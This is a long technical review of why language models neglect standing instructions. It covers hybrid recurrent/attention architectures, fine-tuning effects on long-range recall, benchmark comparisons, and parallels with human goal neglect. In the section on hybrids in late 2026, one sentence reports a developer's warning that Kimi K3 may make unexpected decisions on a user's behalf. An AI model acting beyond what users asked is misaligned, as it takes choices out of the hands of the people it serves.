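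A steady distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't show that a model kept following the rules. A model with a different writing style could stay equally far from GPT-4.1 whether or not it followed them, and a model that ignored a rule from the first turn would show no drift. The finding is therefore compatible with the declines in SEQUOR, which measured rule-following directly and over many more turns.

Dongre and colleagues' evidence on reminders is more useful. In the customer setting, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average distance by 6–12%. A language-model judge also rated the replies closer to the goal, with average scores rising from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The paper reports that reminders consistently lowered the level at which drift settled, but its estimate of that level for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

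Kutomanov's review describes a larger effect in MMMT-IF, a test in which formatting rules accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns. Models followed 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised the share followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

Large gains from a reminder are more likely to come from its position, close to the reply and after most of the competing text, than from reduced dilution. In a 4,000-token text with uniform attention, repeating a 20-token instruction raises its share of attention only from 0.5% to 1%. A reminder also puts the rules in one place, so the model doesn't have to gather them from different parts of the conversation.

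### Decay, competition or weak training

As long as the serving system keeps the whole cache, the kind of decay that weakens a recurrent state can't explain these failures. Attention to an instruction can decline, and artificially raising it reduced drift in LLaMA2. But simple dilution of attention doesn't predict the flat attention within a reply or the recovery when a new rule arrives at turn 41.

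Competition fits more of the results. It accounts for wrong answers that contain overwritten values and for the chatbot that picked up its partner's instruction. It would also explain why rules that arrive one at a time are harder to follow. However, the direct evidence concerns letters and word lists. No experiment here removed competing content from a model that was neglecting an instruction to test whether the model would then follow it.

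The two explanations can both be right, because training affects how well a model handles competition. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt more attention after training on human feedback, though that attention still declined over the conversation. Kutomanov's review cites AdvancedIF, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only when it met every requirement.

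Gong's small transformers provide the strongest evidence that the transformer design isn't the obstacle. After training on the N-back task, two-layer models with a suitable way of encoding position scored at least 4.5 at every distance up to $N = 6$, where the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.15. But the small models had learned only this task, so their success doesn't show that a general-purpose model could learn to resolve every such conflict between an instruction and the text around it.

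## Models that combine recurrent layers with attention

In a hybrid model, an instruction that fades from the recurrent state may still be intact in an attention layer's key-value cache. Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 use this design, although the company MiniMax tried it and gave it up.

### One attention layer in four

Every fourth layer of Olmo Hybrid is an attention layer, and the rest are recurrent. When the model processes "answer only in French", the first three layers write "French" into their recurrent states, and the fourth adds an entry for it to its cache. After 4,000 tokens of English email, the fourth layer can still attend directly to that entry. It adds what it retrieves to the current token's vector, so the recurrent layers above can use the instruction even if their own states have lost it.

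The attention layers may also help while the model is reading the emails. Yarden and colleagues found that information about an earlier request reached the gates of Mamba-2 models late. In a hybrid, the fourth layer could add the content of "list every payment deadline" to the vector of a date, and the layers above it could then store that date more strongly. Yarden and colleagues tested only purely recurrent models, so it is unclear whether trained hybrids do this.

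### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues designed their hybrid for comparison with Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and their training recipes are similar, with small differences in the later stages. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens.

Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens instead of full attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, so their hybrid has the same share of full-attention layers as Olmo 3. The comparison shows whether recurrent layers work better than sliding windows, but not whether a hybrid can match a transformer with full attention in every layer.

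The table gives scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding hidden items in a long text.

| Model | Long-text method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3's windows cover the whole text, so all its layers have direct access to every token, and it scores higher than the hybrid. At 8,000 tokens or more, the windows no longer reach the beginning of the text, and the hybrid scores higher.

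YaRN and DroPE both prepare a model for longer texts. YaRN rescales the attention layers' encoding of position, while DroPE removes it. Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit hybrids because recurrent layers already register the order of tokens. Their headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens is that of a hybrid with DroPE over a transformer, Olmo 3, with YaRN. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points. They report no score for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the other 8.1 points may not be due to the recurrent layers.

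Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, also found that recurrent layers complement full attention better than sliding windows do. They replaced some of the attention layers in pretrained Qwen3 transformers with either recurrent layers or sliding-window attention, using the same data for each version. The versions with recurrent layers scored at least 5.5% higher on long-context tests than the version with sliding windows, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. A 32-billion-parameter hybrid with half its attention layers replaced came within about 1% of the original transformer on reasoning tests after both had the same further training. This is closer to a comparison with full attention than the Olmo experiment, but it covers reasoning rather than recall.

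Merrill and colleagues found that Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo Hybrid, does far worse on RULER. It scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and 0.0 at 64,000. Its developers used different training data, so the lack of attention layers may not explain the whole gap. But Waleffe and colleagues had already found that a small share of attention layers greatly improves recall.

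### Following instructions after further training

Merrill and colleagues also gave the hybrid part of Olmo 3's post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces, then on direct answers to instructions, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell in the table gives Olmo 3's score followed by the hybrid's.

| After training on | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
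|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 77.9 / 80.4 | 30.0 / 31.6 | 43.9 / 49.0 |
| Direct answers | 81.7 / 81.5 | 27.4 / 29.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 |
| Preferred answers | 82.0 / 80.5 | 29.3 / 33.3 | 43.3 / 56.3 |

IFEval and IFBench check whether a reply obeys explicit rules, such as a word limit. The hybrid was slightly ahead on IFBench at every stage and slightly behind on IFEval at the last two. Its larger lead on AlpacaEval reflects the general quality of its replies. The prompts in these tests are mostly short, so the scores show that the hybrid is about as good as Olmo 3 at obeying a rule it has just read, but not whether it would still obey the rule after a long email thread.

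The hybrid was worse at extended reasoning. After the last stage, it solved 10.2% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, while Olmo 3 solved 20.4%. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training examples they had chosen for Olmo 3 need adapting to the hybrid. They did not study how the change in architecture affects safety.

Rounding errors also lowered the hybrid's scores. The scores dropped sharply with a standard compiler optimisation, but storing the recurrent state at 32 bits per number brought them back to a similar level. Small errors probably build up because the layer rewrites its state at every token. A cached key does not accumulate errors this way because the model writes it only once.

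### Recurrent layers build the query

A complete cache helps only if the model looks up the right entry. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that the recurrent layers of a hybrid largely determine what the attention layers look up.

In one test, models read eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and then had to give the value of one key. The test covered Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0 models, which use Mamba-2 and have attention in only four of their 40 layers.

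Zeng and colleagues looked for where retrieval happens by cutting off the upper layers of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and reading an answer from the rest. With up to 19 layers, the model did no better than guessing. Adding the twentieth, an attention layer they call the reader, raised accuracy two thirds of the way from guessing to the full model's score.

They then took two prompts with the same eight pairs, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". At the last token of the ginger prompt, they replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just below the reader with the corresponding output from the banana prompt. Across 100 such pairs of prompts, the model switched to the other prompt's answer 99% of the time, although the question in the text had not changed. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

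Copying only the recurrent states of the three layers, just before the model processed the last token, also worked 99% of the time. When the researchers instead copied only these layers' inputs at the last token, the answer never changed. The recurrent states therefore held the information about which key to look up.

This information affects the reader's query much more than it affects the keys in its cache. The right entry still got the most attention in every prompt without the three layers' contribution to the keys, but in only about half of the prompts without their contribution to the query.

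Removing the model's first three layers, which are recurrent, reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task. Retrieval therefore doesn't depend on these layers' memory of earlier tokens.

Larger models can find the value in more than one way. The 9-billion-parameter model still answered correctly without the three layers below the reader, because later attention layers found the value. Removing the corresponding layers from the 0.8-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy to 13%. In a 27-billion-parameter version, several groups of recurrent layers guided different attention layers, and removing all of these groups left accuracy at 100%. The copying tests therefore show that these layers can control what a model retrieves, but not that every model needs them.

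The same division of labour appears in models with different recurrent layers. Zeng and colleagues moved the relevant layers from a small Qwen model into a small Granite model, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite then answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when they removed its own layers without replacing them. The result also fits Merrill and colleagues' proof that a hybrid can solve some problems neither kind of layer can solve alone, including ones that require tracking a changing state and then using it to look something up.

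### Why an instruction may need both memories

If standing instructions work in the same way, a hybrid could fail to follow "answer only in French" even though the instruction is still in its cache. The request "Summarise this thread" contains no cue for the instruction, so the recurrent layers might have to carry some trace of it through the emails for the model to build a query that finds it. If the trace faded, the attention layers might not retrieve the instruction.

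An attention head could also learn a query that favours system-prompt tokens whatever the current text is about, and the recurrent state would then matter much less for finding the instruction. Zeng and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, because the question they gave the model came only a few tokens before the answer and named the key.

Their method would make a good test, though. A researcher could prepare two conversations with the same number of tokens that differ only in whether the system prompt sets a language. Just before the reply, the researcher would copy the recurrent states from the conversation without the rule into the one with it, leaving the caches unchanged. If the model then answered in English, applying the rule must have depended on the recurrent state.

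### Recall lost after training on reasoning

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* that fine-tuning can damage the attention layers' ability to find distant text. They fine-tuned HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron, hybrids converted from pretrained transformers, on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Before and after this training, they tested whether the models could find an item hidden in up to 256,000 tokens of text.

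The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter HypeNet. The easiest test hides a number in repetitive filler, and the harder ones hide a number or a long random identifier in essays. The last column gives the scores after a repair that needs no training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in filler, 256,000 tokens | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
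| Number in essays, 32,000 | 64.2 | 89.0 | 92.6 |
| Number in essays, 128,000 | 72.4 | 17.4 | 44.0 |
| Number in essays, 256,000 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| Identifier in essays, 32,000 | 53.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Identifier in essays, 128,000 | 83.8 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Identifier in essays, 256,000 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 17.6 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the mathematics score and improved recall at 32,000 tokens, but sharply reduced recall at 128,000 tokens and beyond. This loss did not appear in the test with repetitive filler. Its size varied between models. The 5-billion-parameter HypeNet lost only about 10 points at 256,000 tokens, while Jet-Nemotron's score for finding a number in essays dropped from 95.6 to 57.8 at 32,000.

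The repair, QK-Restore, resets the matrices that produce queries and keys in the full-attention layers to their values before fine-tuning. All other weights keep their fine-tuned values, including the matrices that determine what content an attention layer passes on. Because this restored much of the lost recall and preserved most of the mathematical improvement, the damage must lie largely in which tokens the attention layers attend to. On the number test at 256,000 tokens, however, Jet-Nemotron's score fell further after the repair, from 11.6 to 7.6.

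In a 2-billion-parameter HypeNet, fine-tuning reduced recall of the identifier at 128,000 tokens from 30.4 to 7.6. Restoring only the query matrices raised the score to 24.4, restoring only the key matrices raised it to 13.2, and restoring both raised it to 30.8. Since the query matrices don't directly affect what is written to the cache, much of the missing information was probably still in the cache, and the fine-tuned model's queries failed to retrieve it.

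Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with a theorem about training. It treats a written solution as a chain in which each step depends only on the step before. Under this assumption, the training signal for attention between two tokens shrinks exponentially with the distance between them:

$$g(\tau) \le C' e^{-\tau/W}$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance in tokens, $g(\tau)$ is the average size of the training signal at that distance, $C'$ is a constant, and $W$ sets how quickly the signal fades. Training would therefore keep adjusting the queries and keys for nearby text but do almost nothing to preserve long-range lookup.

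The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, since distant text matters little in a chain of this kind. The measurements support the assumption only in part. The training signal did decline roughly exponentially, but Zhou and colleagues also observed a decline in ordinary pretraining. Tokens in the reasoning traces also recurred over longer distances than in general prose (a scale of about 172 tokens against 115), the opposite of what we would expect if the traces were simply shorter-range text. The success of the repair supports the claim that the queries and keys changed more strongly than the theorem supports its explanation of why they changed.

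Ordinary instruction tuning did not cause the loss. After the 9-billion-parameter HypeNet was trained on Tulu-3, a set of example instructions and answers, its recall of the identifier at 256,000 tokens rose from 52.0 to 86.8, and its IFEval score rose from 14.0 to 27.2. Fine-tuning on a second collection of reasoning traces improved its programming but reduced the same recall score from 52.0 to 40.6. A developer who wants a hybrid to reason at length and still follow its system prompt should test recall again after reasoning training.

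These results may not carry over to Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 or other models that were hybrids from the start of training, since both models in the study began as transformers. The main experiments also didn't include an ordinary transformer with the same fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the weakness is specific to hybrids. Damage to attention layers could plausibly matter more in a hybrid because it has fewer of them.

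### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built its MiniMax-Text-01 model as a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. For its M2 model in 2025, it went back to full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the tests MiniMax first relied on, including MMLU and the long-text benchmark LongBench. At a larger scale, it was clearly weak at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The team devised new measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun did not know whether these measures would still predict real performance in an even larger model, and the team had not tested this.

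Sun also describes three practical obstacles and considers all of them solvable. Linear attention is more sensitive to low numerical precision. Serving systems need a way to reuse the recurrent state when many requests begin with the same text, such as a shared system prompt. The design also has to work with speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens using little compute and the main model checks them together.

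MiniMax's published figures, in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), compare full attention with a different hybrid, in which sliding windows replaced full attention in some layers. The team tried many such versions, continuing pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The RULER scores in the table were measured before fine-tuning, and the other scores after it.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
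|---|---|---|
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Following explicit rules (IFBench) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecom (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

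The windows did not hurt performance on RULER at 32,000 tokens, but they reduced recall at 128,000. The two customer-service tests come closest to testing a standing instruction, because the model has to follow a company's policy throughout a conversation. Full attention scored much higher on one of these tests and lower on the other.

This is weak evidence against hybrids with recurrent layers. Recurrent layers worked better than sliding windows in both the Olmo comparison and Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiments. MiniMax also introduced the windows after its model had learned with full attention, and Sun reports that attention heads specialised in retrieval form early and are hard to change later. The original linear-attention hybrid's weakness on multi-hop tasks is more relevant, but MiniMax gives no scores for it in either of its accounts.

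MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention rather than recurrent layers. Its M3 model, released in June 2026, selects blocks of the cache and attends only to those. MiniMax reports that this matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities. At a million tokens, M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token.

### Hybrids in late 2026

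Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion from MiniMax. Its paper *Kimi Linear* compares models of matched scale and reports that a hybrid with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full-attention layer equalled or beat full attention on short texts, on long texts and after reinforcement learning. Differences between the recurrent layers may partly explain the disagreement, since Kimi Delta Attention can use the delta rule to correct individual associations and Lightning Attention can't.

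Moonshot then used the design in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. This shows that the design can work at a very large scale, but without a full-attention version of K3 for comparison, we can't tell whether the recurrent layers hurt its performance. Kimi (2026) acknowledges that the recurrent layers made it harder to reuse computation when prompts begin with the same text, and describes a new implementation that solves the problem. Moonshot's service now reuses stored computation for over 90% of input in coding tasks. Kimi (2026) also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and recommends putting more explicit limits in the system prompt, but reports no measurements of how well K3 follows them.

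NVIDIA uses even less attention. Its white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and expert layers, which process each token separately, with only "a select few" attention layers. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model in the family has 550 billion parameters, can read a million tokens, and has built-in support for speculative decoding, another obstacle on Sun's list.

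Alibaba has kept Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen models. According to the cloud provider Vultr, the flagship Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and combines Gated DeltaNet with gated full attention in 92 layers. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists three Gated DeltaNet layers for each sparse attention layer.

Moonshot made a similar change between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, both models have 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers. The other 24 layers attend to the whole text in K3, but in K3.1 Pro they attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query, chosen by a learned selector.

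| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | None | Sparse |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |
| Qwen3.8 | Gated DeltaNet | Full, gated |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 sparse |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba-2 | A few, full |

Sparse attention adds another way for a model to miss an instruction. In a million-token text, each query in K3.1 Pro's attention layers reaches at most 0.2% of the positions. If the selector doesn't pick "French" when the model starts its reply, those layers can't use the instruction for that token, however well the query would have matched it. The word stays in the cache, so this would be instruction neglect rather than forgetting. The selector can pick it for the next token, but by then the model may have begun its reply in English.

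## Whether fixed-state models lose goals as people do

People also break rules that they can still repeat. Psychologists call this *goal neglect*. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) define it in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* as disregarding a task requirement despite having understood and remembered it. They found it in some healthy adults, and very often in people with damage to the brain's frontal lobes, which help organise behaviour around goals.

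People who neglect a goal usually still remember it, so a lack of storage doesn't explain their failure. Fixed-state models, like people, work from a limited memory that changes as they take in more text, but this similarity alone doesn't show that they lose goals in the same way.

### A rule that people could state but did not follow

In *The central executive component of working memory*, an early report of these experiments, Duncan describes a patient who was given scissors and string but was not supposed to cut yet. The patient began cutting at once and, when someone pointed this out, kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

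Such incidents are hard to study because they are rare and unpredictable, so Duncan designed a task that produces them more often. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers appear on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds, with the two items in each pair side by side. The participant has to read out the letters on one side and ignore the numbers. An instruction at the start, such as "watch left", specifies the side. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears briefly. Plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and minus means the left.

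Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started. Yet all 15 correctly stated the rule before and after the block, and two pieces of paper with the words "plus" and "minus" lay on the matching sides of the table the whole time. Seven of them followed the rule later, after the researchers had drawn attention to it, so the task was not simply too fast for them.

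Duncan also tested seven patients whose head injuries had mainly damaged the frontal lobes, and five of them failed. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) describes a similar experiment in which patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy people until the sign appeared. After that, they mostly kept to the original side, without hesitating or trying to correct themselves.

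In healthy people, neglect was closely linked to low scores on a test of solving unfamiliar problems. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average neglected the sign, and no one who scored more than one standard deviation above average did. Few participants had scores that extreme, though.

### The effect of longer instructions

The instructions people hear before a task can matter more than what the task requires them to do. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan and colleagues in which participants saw pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in only colour or only shape, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both or neither, participants had to do nothing.

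One group also learned a second task, adding the digits whenever no shapes appeared. Before the main trials, the researchers told this group that shapes would always appear, so both groups then did the same work. But the group with the longer instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule, for example by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both respects.

Duncan and colleagues concluded that people build a mental model of a task from its instructions, and that the parts of this model compete for limited room. Bhandari and Duncan later revised this account. They tested 32 adults on tasks with two separate sub-tasks each. In one sub-task, participants touched a box containing a lower-case letter, unless there was a dot beneath that box, in which case they had to touch the dot. They neglected such exceptions more often when the same sub-task had extra rules, but extra rules in the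 other sub-task made no difference.

The total number of rules therefore matters less than how many of them people have to keep apart within one part of the task. This may also explain the 2008 result, since both tasks in that study used pairs of digits and participants may have treated them as a single task.

The order of instructions can matter too. Duncan asked 38 adults to press a key whenever a dot appeared during the letter task. Those who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.2 dots in the first block, while those who heard about them after the long letter instructions missed 6.6. The groups were small, and the order did not affect neglect of the plus and minus signs.

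### The memory-for-goals model

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain how a goal can lose control of behaviour without disappearing. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps goals in a special store, with the latest always on top. Altmann and Trafton treat goals as ordinary memories that fade and compete. Each goal has an activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour:

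$$m = \ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $m$ is the activation, $n$ is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and $T$ is the time since the person formed it.

The formula comes from ACT-R, a general theory of human thinking. *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change in a Mobile Health System* explains that in ACT-R each use of a memory adds activation, which then decays as a power of time. If each addition decays as $t^{-1/2}$ and the $n$ uses are spread evenly over the time $T$, they add up to about $2n/\sqrt{T}$. Taking the logarithm turns the factor of 2 into an added constant that is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect which goal has the highest activation.

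Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can retrieve a goal about ten times a second. Two seconds of concentration therefore give a new goal 20 retrievals and an activation of $\ln(20/\sqrt 2)$, or 2.65. If the person then stops retrieving the goal, its activation falls to 0.95 after a minute.

A goal directs behaviour when its activation is higher than that of other goals, so decay alone doesn't stop it. Suppose the person formed another goal ten seconds ago and also retrieved it 20 times. Its activation is 1.84, which is higher than the older goal's, so it directs behaviour instead. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competitor the *interference level*. Concentrating on a goal for longer helps it exceed this level, but also makes it compete more strongly with later goals.

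A cue can bring the older goal back. In this example, the cue has to add about 0.9 to the goal's activation. It can do so only if the person has already linked it to the goal, normally by thinking of both at once before the interruption.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which solvers must set goals aside and return to them. Studies of interruptions partly support the model. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to return to their goal after longer interruptions, as decay predicts, but also after more complex ones. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), people with greater working-memory capacity were more accurate after an interruption but no quicker to resume, although the model predicts both.

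The model explains only part of goal neglect. Participants could state the rule about the signs when asked, perhaps because the question worked as a cue. But fifteen people ignored the signs, which should also have been cues because participants had learned what they meant and saw one in every trial.

In the model, retrieving a goal raises $n$ and so strengthens the goal, whereas reading from a Mamba layer's recurrent state leaves that state unchanged. However, the information read enters the token's vector, and higher layers can write it into their own states, which could work like rehearsal. It is unclear whether trained models refresh an instruction this way while reading 4,000 tokens of email.

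### Stating the broken rule

Both people and deployed language models can usually state a rule that they have broken. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. They counted a rule as neglected if a participant responded correctly on fewer than 25% of the trials that called for it. By this measure, participants neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of these cases, they still recalled the rule correctly at the end. In the other 35%, they may have forgotten the rule rather than neglected it.

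The language models in Zhu and Yuan's experiment could state the rule in 88.6% of their failures. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for people, because a single bad reply counted as a failure for a model, while a person had to break a rule repeatedly before it counted. Zhu and Yuan could also question the model in a copy of each conversation. This isn't possible with people, and asking them to state a rule can lead them to start following it.

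No one seems to have published a version of this test for a purely recurrent model. Paulo and colleagues' experiment with facts suggests that neglect is possible in such a model but doesn't show how common it is.

### More rules and more work

Transformers, like people, do worse with more rules. SEQUOR found a larger decline with three rules than with one, and GPT-4o rarely followed ten formatting rules at once. But each extra rule in these tests also gave the model more to do, so the tests don't show whether the length of the instructions matters by itself, as it did in the 2008 experiment.

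Workload clearly affected GPT-4o mini in Kutomanov's word-replacement test, where the model could follow only half as many rules when every word needed replacing. The 2008 experiment found no such effect in people. Biondo found that making the task itself more complex sometimes increased neglect, mainly when the added difficulty was closely tied to the event people tended to neglect.

An experimenter could repeat the 2008 design with language models by adding rules for a type of request that never arrives, and telling the model that no such request will come. In a transformer, the extra rules would add keys that compete for attention. In a fixed-state model, they would add overlapping content to the recurrent state, though the French instruction would still take up very little of its capacity. None of the tests with several standing rules included a purely recurrent model.

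### When neglect begins

Goal neglect in people and drift in language models have nearly opposite time courses. In Duncan's task, 60 of the 90 adults followed the rule about the signs in the first four trials. Of the other 30, 14 began to follow it in the next four trials, but after that almost no one started without a prompt. People who had followed the rule once very rarely failed to follow it later. Bhandari and Duncan found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people worked out how to turn the instructions into actions.

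A chatbot that drifts typically follows its instructions at first and stops later. This happened in SEQUOR even with a single rule that applied to every reply. Following a rule once seems to keep people from neglecting it afterwards, but it doesn't reliably do so for transformers.

Biondo found that people behave more like a drifting chatbot when they have had a lot of practice at the ordinary part of a task and the special rule applies only rarely. Under these conditions they made more errors, and more of these came late in the task. A fair comparison would therefore use a rule that applies only occasionally, such as "reply in French if the customer mentions Canada", and include both transformers and fixed-state models.

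### Human forgetting curves and mixed decay

People forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) note that many studies describe this with a power law, in which recall after a time $t$ is proportional to $t^{-d}$ for some constant $d$. With $d = 1/2$, as in the memory-for-goals formula, each tenfold increase in time reduces recall to 32% of its previous value.

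A single state channel with a constant decay factor fades exponentially instead, losing the same fraction of its content at every token.

A Mamba model has many channels with different factors, and together they can produce a much more human-looking curve. The table shows the single channel first, then the plain average of four channels with factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The weighted average weights each of these four channels in proportion to the square root of the fraction it loses per token, so the fast-fading channels count most. The last column follows a power law with $d = 1/2$.

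| Tokens later | One channel, 0.999 | Plain average of four | Weighted average of four | Power law, $1/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

The plain average drops by about a quarter of the original amount with each tenfold increase in time until almost nothing is left, so it is closer to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale than to a power law. The weighted average is closer to a power law, since it falls to 31% of its previous value between 10 and 100 tokens and to 28% between 100 and 1,000. Beyond 10,000 tokens, both averages collapse because even the slowest channel has lost its content. Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that the same eventually happens in any layer whose largest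 decay factor is below 1.

Over the first few thousand tokens, a set of exponential channels can look much like human memory. Human forgetting curves are hard to interpret for the same reason, because if each person forgot exponentially but at a different rate, the average over many people would also flatten out over time.

These figures measure what share of the content remains in the state, not how often the model recalls it correctly. A model might correctly recall an item that has mostly faded if nothing interferes with it, or fail to recall one that has barely faded. Wang and colleagues measured an exponential decline in how much earlier tokens influence Mamba's output, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether a fixed-state model's recall of an instruction follows an exponential curve, a power law or neither.

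### Word lists in an LSTM and in transformers

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, compared memory for exact words in an LSTM and several transformers. Each text described a person writing down a list of nouns, taking a break and then reading the list again. The researchers measured the probability each model gave the nouns. If a model remembered the list, it should have given the nouns a much higher probability the second time.

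The table gives a model's surprise at the second list as a percentage of its surprise at the first, for lists of ten unrelated nouns. A score near 100% means that seeing the first list did not help the model predict the second.

| Transformer | Same list | Same nouns in a new order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on about 8 million web documents | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| 12-layer model trained on encyclopedia text | 88% | 92% | 99% |

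GPT-2 retrieved both the nouns and their order. Its recall hardly changed when the text between the lists grew from 26 to 435 tokens, or when the list grew from three nouns to ten, though people do worse as lists get longer.

The LSTM's memory was less precise. It helped only with the first nouns in the list, and only when the text in between was short. The order of the nouns made no difference, and the LSTM did better when they were related in meaning, such as names of birds. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM kept a rough, quickly fading gist of the list, while the transformers could look up individual words.

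Training explains part of this difference. The LSTM learned from the same encyclopedia text as the weaker transformer, whose recall was also poor, so comparing the LSTM with GPT-2 exaggerates the effect of architecture. An untrained transformer showed no recall at all. But the attention mechanism was also necessary. Scrambling GPT-2's query and key matrices raised its score for repeated lists of related nouns from 3% to 90%, which means it showed almost no recall of them.

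A gist like this might be enough to follow "answer only in French" but not an exact word limit. The LSTM result may not apply to Mamba, which did not exist at the time and has a different kind of state. Hossain and colleagues later found that Mamba tends to lose numbers and names, which suggests a similar weakness with exact details.

### Competition from similar goals

In the memory-for-goals model, people can't delete old goals, so those goals interfere with new ones. Psychologists still disagree about how much human forgetting comes from such interference and how much from the passage of time. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* combines the two. In its model, time weakens the link between an item and its context, and distractions damage the item itself. People can counteract both by mentally refreshing what they want to remember.

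Transformers show strong interference without any decay. Wang and Sun's models gave values that later updates had replaced, and Gong's models wrongly accepted letters that matched at a nearby position. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when a rule changed. Six transformers had to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. They sorted 27–44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70–80% for people in earlier studies, and followed the previous rule in 31–50% of trials. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation went on.

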